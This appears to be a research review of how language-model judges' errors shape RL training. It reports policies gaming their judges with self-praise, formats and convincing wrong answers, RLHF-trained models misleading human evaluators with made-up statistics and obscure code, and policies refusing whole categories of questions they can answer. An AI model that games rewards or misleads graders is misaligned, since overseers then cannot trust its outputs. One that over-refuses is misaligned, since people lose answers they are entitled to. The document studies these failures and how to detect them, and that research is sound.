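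Researchers tested four features: particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, in a separate run, on general instructions.

To find when hacking began, the researchers tracked two quantities at each step: the average gap between the score with the bonus and the score without it, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They smoothed both over five steps and found the first step where both passed their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and used the earliest and latest results as its range.

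| Training questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Polite closing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

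The *odds ratio* measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, over the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would.

According to Wang and colleagues, a feature spreads early if it appears in answers that deserve high scores anyway. Training on the real task then makes the feature more common, and the bonus adds to the effect. If the feature appears mostly in poor answers, training on the real task works against it.

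The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but there are only six runs, and both of the late ones involve self-praise. The odds ratio also depends on the period used to measure it. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the fixed format and 0.78 for the medical run with particular words. Based on those ratios, the format should have spread sooner, but its onset came 210 steps later. The 60-step period also ends only eight steps before the earliest onset, so the bonus may already have affected some of the answers.

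The two combinations without hacking were polite closing phrases on general instructions and the fixed format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model seldom produced these features on those tasks and would have needed longer training to find them, which would fit the exposure account.

How fast a feature spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. In five of the six runs with hacking, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how long the format took to spread from 20% to 30% of answers.

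### What hacking cost, and how to detect it

All six runs with hacking did worse on tests of their training task than the same training without a bonus. On a test of instruction following, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3. The score fell to 27.3 with a bonus for particular words or the fixed format, and to 23.7 with a bonus for self-praise.

The damage was less obvious in two of the medical runs. Models trained with a bonus for particular words or polite phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2, above the original model's 42.8 but below the 47.4 from training without a bonus. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would see an improvement and might miss the hacking. General benchmarks could also mislead. On Arena-Hard, which uses an automated judge, the model that had learned self-praise from general instructions scored 10.5, while the one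 trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

Most developers can't separate the undeserved part of a score as CHERRL does, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in ordinary training logs. The agent gets the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that may be earning undeserved credit, counts how often it appears, and examines the training steps where it begins to spread.

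The better version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs. In five of them, it dated the hacking to within 16 steps of the reference. In the fixed-format run it was 82 steps late, though still inside the reference range. Simpler monitors, which examined a few answers at each of 16 steps without comparing across steps, missed three of the six runs. The test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also looked for one planted feature at a time, while a real judge may overrate several.

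### How the two accounts fit together

A feature spreads when answers that contain it score above the group's average. Exposure and the odds ratio describe different parts of this process. Exposure measures how often a policy receives an undeserved reward, while the odds ratio indicates whether the answers that receive it are otherwise good or bad.

Neither the odds ratio nor exposure is enough alone to predict how soon a model will find an error. A content-free answer is never correct, so its odds ratio is always zero, and by Wang and colleagues' account a model should find it very late. But in the runs with two planted patterns, Lyu and colleagues' policies began exploiting such answers within 40 to 60 steps. Their judges gave these answers full marks, which more than made up for their lack of quality. Exposure doesn't account for features that become more common because they accompany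 good work, so a developer who measured only their initial frequency could underestimate how soon they would spread.

Both accounts also require researchers to know what to look for. Lyu and colleagues measured 14 known patterns in a small policy, and they warn that larger policies may find others. Huang and colleagues' larger policy learned to exploit its judge without planted examples, so the lack of exploitation in small-policy runs without such examples is weak evidence that larger policies won't exploit their judges.

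Even a known exploit can be hard to measure while it is rare. EleutherAI, a research group, started a model's reasoning with text that made cheating on coding problems more likely, then corrected for this to estimate how often the model would cheat without that text. Early in training, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low, partly because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning with no sign of an intention to cheat. The trend in the estimates still predicted which exploits would become common, but this was easier to predict because the model learned from examples of cheating rather than from rewards.

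Even when researchers can measure well how often a model cheats at the start of training, that rate may not determine how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which models could cheat on programming tests. Models that cheated more at the start did not always take less time to reach a 50% cheating rate. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing. Timing may also differ between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for ways to cheat.

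Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks how rewards on one prompt change behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Using the simulator to choose the order of prompts delayed onset by 96.6% on average. This is the best evidence so far that predictions from small models can carry over to larger ones, although both models are small by current standards and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance.

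Some of a judge's errors are so common that a policy doesn't need to discover them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths against judges that weren't given the correct answers, without planting any patterns. In one pairing, the judge already accepted about 27% of the policy's wrong answers before training. After 150 steps, it accepted 91% of the policy's answers to separate problems, up from 57%, while the policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers it accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in the working. Exposure correctly predicts that a policy will exploit such a common error early, but not which kinds of mistake will spread, because the mistakes don't form a short list of recognizable patterns.

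## How a judge's doubt about a kind of question becomes a refusal

A judge can also do damage by rejecting right answers. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, such errors mostly delayed learning, because a policy that lost credit for one form of answer could switch to another. A policy that is allowed to say "I don't know" can also avoid rejection if it stops answering. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this option in 814 training runs to learn which of a grader's verdicts change a policy's behaviour on questions it never saw in training.

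### The experiment

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Most runs used 120 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty, on 750 questions from one of three collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open). Each run ended with a test on about 750 new questions.

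The graders included an answer key, several judge models about the size of the policies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. A second version of one small judge was given the correct answer. For the final test, an answer counted as right if either the key or a separate check by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of a sample.

Each small judge returns the probability that an answer is correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, four of them accepted between 18% and 55% of the policies' wrong answers on PopQA, so the policies had little reason to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

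A grader this strict must reject many right answers, however accurate it is. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a grader that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 35/83). One judge needed a threshold of 0.98 to bring its acceptance rate down to 35%. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer fell below the threshold and received no reward.

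### Verdicts on single answers

One of the graders accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily so that they followed no pattern. After the policy trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the chance rate. The policy had memorized which wrong answers earned credit and learned nothing it could use on new questions.

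Real judges had only a slightly larger effect on new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was 3 points. Lenient judges still did harm, because the policies they trained never learned to abstain. After training with one of these judges, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

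To test whether correct verdicts carry over better, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The untrained policy answers every question 32 times, and the rule gives its most common answer except on the questions where the fewest samples agree. On those it abstains, and the number of abstentions is set to match the trained policy's. If training had taught the policy which of its answers were reliable, it would score higher than the rule.

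The trained policies scored about the same as the rule. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below it on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw correct answers scored 1.0 above, but neither of these two gains was statistically clear.

Average scores could hide a policy's gains on some facts and losses on others, so Yue and Vance also tracked each question. The table gives changes per 100 new questions.

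| Grader | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net gain compared with own-vote training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own majority vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | – |
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Judge shown the correct answer | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures for matching sets of runs.)

The first row is a baseline because its grader, built from the policy's own votes, has no outside knowledge, so the changes it produces come from training itself. The other graders' knowledge adds about one corrected answer per hundred and didn't help the policies choose which answers to drop. The policies abstained on more of their confident errors than the rule did, but they also dropped confident right answers, which were about six times as common.

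This result probably depends on the task. Learning the capital of one country doesn't help a policy name the author of an unrelated book. But in arithmetic one method works for every sum, and training with a perfect grader greatly improved the models that Egashira and colleagues tested. Yue and Vance's finding therefore applies to separate facts, and doesn't show that correct verdicts fail to teach general skills.

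Independent work supports their findings about abstention but only partly supports those about answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models and a third on similar questions. They used the training method from *TruthRL* (2025), which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The untrained models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined. Withholding an untrained model's answers where its samples disagreed most in meaning gave about the same result, 84.6%.

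But training also corrected about five more answers than it spoiled for every 100 questions answered, well above Yue and Vance's figure. One possible reason is that these models reasoned in writing before they answered, which gave training more to improve, while Yue and Vance's policies replied in a few words.

### The capitals of former states

The judges' verdicts on a whole category of questions had a much larger effect. Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At the 35% setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those correct answers.

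Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day capitals. After training with this judge, it refused 98% of the former-state questions it had answered correctly and 1% of the present-day ones. Three other judges led it to refuse 89% to 94% of the former-state questions. Qwen, the other policy, refused 53% to 82%.

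Strictness explains part of this loss. Yue and Vance also trained policies with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, so that these policies abstained about as often as the policies trained with judges. They refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals with Llama and 19% with Qwen.

To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a grader that copied one strict judge's rejections on the training questions, and they set its verdicts on the twelve by hand. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows how many of the known former-state capitals the policies later refused, averaged over two runs.

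| Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A second version is even more convincing, because its grader was lenient enough that the policies seldom abstained. Llama refused 5% of questions about the capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. Each group had three runs, and the two groups' results didn't overlap. Overall abstention on new questions was 8% in the first group and 6% in the second, so the twelve rejections made Llama refuse most questions in that category without making it more cautious in general.

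The policy learns such a narrow boundary only if the grader accepts similar questions outside it. Some graders rejected whole types of question but none about capitals. Policies trained with these graders abstained on about two thirds of all new questions, but on at most 2% of those about the capitals of former states. Another grader rejected some questions of every kind, including most of those about capitals. Llama trained with this grader refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones.

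### Further than the judge

The trained policies also refused questions whose answers their own judge would have accepted. When Llama named the capital correctly, one judge still rejected 84% of its answers for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with that judge separated the two groups more sharply, refusing 89% of the same questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones.

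The reward plausibly explains why the policy refuses a whole kind of question. Suppose the policy can recognize a question about a former state but can't predict which answers the judge will accept. If the judge accepts 16% of them, answering earns 0.16 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.5, so the policy does best by refusing all such questions. If the judge accepts 54% of answers about present-day capitals, the policy does best by answering all of those questions. This can be only part of the explanation, because Yue and Vance found that a simple expected-reward rule did not account for the differences between judges.

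The policies could still name most of the capitals they refused to give, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the answer. Yue and Vance blocked the first token of each refusal and made the policy continue, repeating this up to five times if it refused another way. Policies trained with the four strict judges then gave the right capital for 95% of Llama's refusals and 90% of Qwen's. Most of these answers were the same as before training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that models choose "unknown" on questions they can answer, although it attributes this mainly to fine-tuning on examples.

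### Why the usual measures miss the loss

Former states make up a small part of any general test. The 750 regular new questions included only 11 about their capitals that Llama could answer correctly, so refusing all 11 raises the abstention rate by 1.5 points. The policy may also answer more questions of other kinds. Across the three collections, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 correct answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. The strict judges, however, concentrated the refusals in particular categories.

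A judge with a sensible threshold can still cause these refusals. A developer might set the judge to accept as many answers as an answer key would. For Llama with two of the judges, this setting gave nearly the same true reward on PopQA as the lenient setting, with a third as many wrong answers. Yet Llama refused 42% and 38% of the former-state capital questions. These rates were unstable, ranging from 10% to 68% in single runs. With the other two judges, Llama refused only 3% and 7%.

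Yue and Vance recommend a check before training. The developer samples the untrained model, keeps the answers it gives consistently, and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. The check requires suitable categories but no answer key. A single category for all capitals would have hidden the problem, because most training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, so a panel does not replace the check.

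### How far the finding extends

The judges also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". After policies refused half of the five such answers in the regular test, Yue and Vance tried the saved policies on 2,569 new questions. Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had consistently answered correctly, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. But when the judges accepted as many answers as the key, Llama's extra loss of correct answers disappeared. On questions about people's occupations, the strict judges' policies refused less than those trained with random rejections, so a judge may preserve answers in some categories while removing them in others.

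Both lost categories come from PopQA, and Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals after seeing that judges rejected such answers. They also trained three smaller models in 446 further runs, where rejections again carried over to new questions, but more weakly. So the effect doesn't simply shrink as models grow. We can't tell from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether the effect keeps growing in much larger ones.

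These experiments are unusually clear because the answers are short, so researchers can check each one and compare it with what the model said before. Long answers are harder to sort into right, wrong and refused. Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster in any category, so Yue and Vance couldn't use the task to test the idea and trained no policies on it.

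Separate evidence suggests that very few examples can change when a model abstains. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for ten updates on a single arithmetic problem that left out a necessary fact. They trained it to imitate a copy of itself that had instructions to abstain when a question was unanswerable. Its success on other unanswerable questions, in subjects from mathematics to history, rose from 47% to 86%. Restoring the missing fact to the training problem removed the gain. The method involves no judge, and the change was useful and spread across subjects. The result therefore supports the claim that a few examples can change when a model abstains, but not the claim that the change stays within one category of question.

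### What a policy can recognize in a new question

Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means nothing carries over to new questions, and a value of 1 means the effect is equally strong on both.

| Grader's error | Share that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
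| Rejects a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A judge's errors carry over to new questions when the policy can detect what triggers them. Errors on questions about a former state carry over because the policy can detect that topic in a new question. Errors that favor long answers also carry over, since the policy can write a long answer to any question. Errors on an arbitrary set of questions don't, because the policy can't detect whether a new question belongs to the set.

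The form of an answer can even carry over in a way that helps the policy. With one judge, Llama's answers to NQ-open questions became about twice as long, often full sentences, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Sonnet's check was lenient on a few of these, but most of the 14 that Yue and Vance read were clear corrections. But in a run with a smaller model and no KL penalty, the policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

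Showing each question only once reduces memorized errors but not the refusals. In one comparison, Yue and Vance replaced 750 TriviaQA questions, each seen about five times, with 3,840 seen once. The extra refusals, in which the model withheld answers that the judge would reject, were about as frequent as before.

### When right answers fail everywhere

An answer key can cause refusals too. On NQ-open, the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because they didn't match its short reference strings. These errors occurred across all kinds of question, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions. In four of six runs, Qwen learned to say "I don't know" to everything. When Yue and Vance blocked those four policies from refusing, the key accepted only 4% of their answers, compared with 26% of the untrained model's, so training had made the answers worse as well.

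*TruthRL* reports a similar collapse. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the judge that supplied the rewards, the policy abstained on nearly all questions. Its rate of correct answers fell from 56.6% to about zero, probably because the checker rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point, may not stop it from learning to refuse. The gradients from the reward and the penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy answers. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. As answers become rare, the penalty weakens along with the reward's ability to correct the policy.

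The collapse also requires that answering everything gets less reward than abstaining, and that questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer. Without shared parameters, the policy could learn to abstain only where it should. Qwen on NQ-open easily meets the first condition, since the key accepted about 26% of its answers and abstaining gets the same reward as an answer with a 50% chance of acceptance. The proof covers a much simpler policy than a real language model, but Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve.

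### The policy's own vote as the grader

If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a policy might instead learn from its own answers when to abstain. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of the policy's answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method requires 24,000 short answers and no judge, whereas a judge may have to grade 30,720 answers in every run.

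This method scored an average of 0.2 points lower than using the real answer key across the six combinations of model and question collection, which is well within the uncertainty. The trained Qwen model refused 9% of the questions about the capitals of former states and the trained Llama model refused 11%, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge. Requiring all 32 samples to agree raised these refusal rates to 24% and 59%, because the untrained models were less consistent about former states.

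The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. For Qwen on TriviaQA, answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded answers where abstaining would have scored higher. The policy trained with the vote scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples removed the gap, but finding the right number requires a set of questions with known answers.

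A majority answer can also reinforce itself if the policy votes again during training. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that when two answers compete, the one with more than half the probability becomes more likely, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common on harder questions. Yue and Vance avoid this loop by collecting all the votes before training.

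Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a reason why majority votes work despite their mistakes. They compared the average update from different rewards with the update from an answer key on maths problems. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative score means the policy moves away from what it would learn from the key. Majority votes scored 0.997. Reversing about 20% of the key's verdicts at random left the score near 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29. Reversing about 30% by that rule lowered it below zero.

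Wrong votes on separate problems thus push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out, while errors that follow a shared rule add up, as the rejected capitals did. Errors from a misconception that affects many questions would also add up, and a vote can't expose the misconception. Even without such a misconception, training with the answer key worked better in maths than training with the vote. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was right on 84.5% of test problems with the key and 77.2% with the vote, up from 74.7% before training.

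In Yue and Vance's experiments, better graders also kept a small lead over the vote. Sonnet averaged 2.0 points more and the judge that saw the correct answers 3.1 more, and their policies kept answering for all the capitals they had known.

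## Why convincing wrong answers earn reward

A grader who rejects right answers can teach a policy to stop answering, but when a grader accepts wrong ones, the policy keeps answering and learns to write the kind of wrong answer that gets accepted. *Plausibility grading* means accepting an answer because it looks right, without establishing that it is right. People and automated judges both do this when checking is slow or difficult, and psychologists studied it in people long before anyone trained a language model on grades.

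### Empty lectures and irrelevant neuroscience

In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Fox", an expert on game theory and physician education. He gave a lecture that was humorous, engaging and meaningless. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists 55 listeners in three groups, most of them educators and administrators. According to Education Week (2014), the listeners rated the lecture extremely favourably.

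The study had no comparison lecture with real content, so it can't show how much the delivery added to the ratings. Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and concluded in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* that the lecture had not misled anyone into believing they had learned something. As Education Week describes the result, students may enjoy such a lecture but know that they have learned nothing from it. Their favourable ratings could still reflect enjoyment alone, and a training algorithm that receives only the ratings can't distinguish enjoyment from learning.

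Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2008. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, such as the difficulty of taking another person's point of view, while a bad one merely restated the finding. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

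Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It didn't make them more satisfying to 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists three later studies that confirmed the basic effect, one using the same materials. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found a mild effect among laypeople.

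In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) had 430 people rate explanations online on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but the researchers found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Even some specialists gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the finding.

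The effect also varies with the material. Väth and colleagues had 887 university students each rate one version of a single explanation from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one. Readers' existing beliefs matter too. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result matched their beliefs and faulted it when it didn't.

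Neuroscience is only one such feature. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. These preferences are modest on average, and knowing the subject seems to offer some protection against them. But training adjusts a policy's answers to suit its raters, and nobody adjusted the explanations in these studies that way.

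### Training that made people worse graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A reward model scored the result. One version of the reward model was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on the general preferences of users of a chatbot website.

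In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

People then graded answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For reading, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Graders earned more money for correct verdicts.

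| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

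The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the reading policy's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The trained programming policy wrote incorrect programs that had fewer separate functions, were harder to read, and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find because its layout was clearer.

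The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

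They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept their other changes, they saw no hacking, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but the change of model or the added reasoning may also have helped prevent the hacking. Their definition of hacking was also narrower than usual, since it counted a run only if accuracy fell.

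The critics found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The team adds that many training systems shorten long texts.

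The reply is a better justification for using a reward model that can't check the passage than for using a policy that can't read it. The experiment is still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers after this kind of training. But it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a policy that can find the right answer can also earn reward by giving it.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

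A judge that sees the whole question may still not work out the answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this by training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems. It then judged them without seeing the correct answers, and Zhou trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

After two rounds, Zhou checked the policy's answers to 1,319 other problems against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training algorithm had used. The share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

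The policy's wrong answers had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The newly accepted errors were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic rather than empty phrases or padding, and on average they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted earlier.

Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share that Llama-3.1-8B accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that the larger Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's overestimate hardly changed, so the judge's rewards, not DPO itself, had made the overestimate grow.

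Wang found a similar pattern with GRPO and judges that stayed fixed throughout training. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The policy correctly worked out that the children drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave this answer an 82% chance of being correct, even though it only had to add three numbers to find the mistake.

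Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones from the same family, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers late in training. The other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. The judges were not the only reason accuracy stayed flat. Even training with an answer key gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, though it raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points.

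Accuracy during training could also mislead a developer. In 11 of Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge, the share of right answers among the training samples rose early on. In the four combinations Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to the answer it was already most likely to give, which was right about as often as before.

### How far the score can rise above the truth

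Every answer that a judge accepts is either right or wrong, so the pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

At the start of Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

About 72% of the accepted answers were already wrong before training. In the run for which Zhou gives both rates, the true-positive rate barely changed during training while the false-positive rate rose to 0.906, so nearly all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

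Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the first equation gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything.

If accuracy and the pass rate come from the same answers, this bound must hold, because no pass rate can exceed 1. Zhou instead uses the accuracy from before training, so an experiment could refute the bound, as Zhou says it could, but only if accuracy falls. We learn more from the experiments about how close training comes to the bound.

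| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, with written reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou kept accuracy low in the first two rows by turning off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer. This let Zhou vary accuracy without changing the problems, but the most dramatic result therefore comes from a model performing well below its ability. When the same model reasoned in writing, there was far less room for inflation.

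A small gap doesn't prove that the judge can recognize errors. After training with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them. A high average accuracy can also hide a group of hard problems on which nearly all answers are wrong, and the judge's score on those problems could be far too high.

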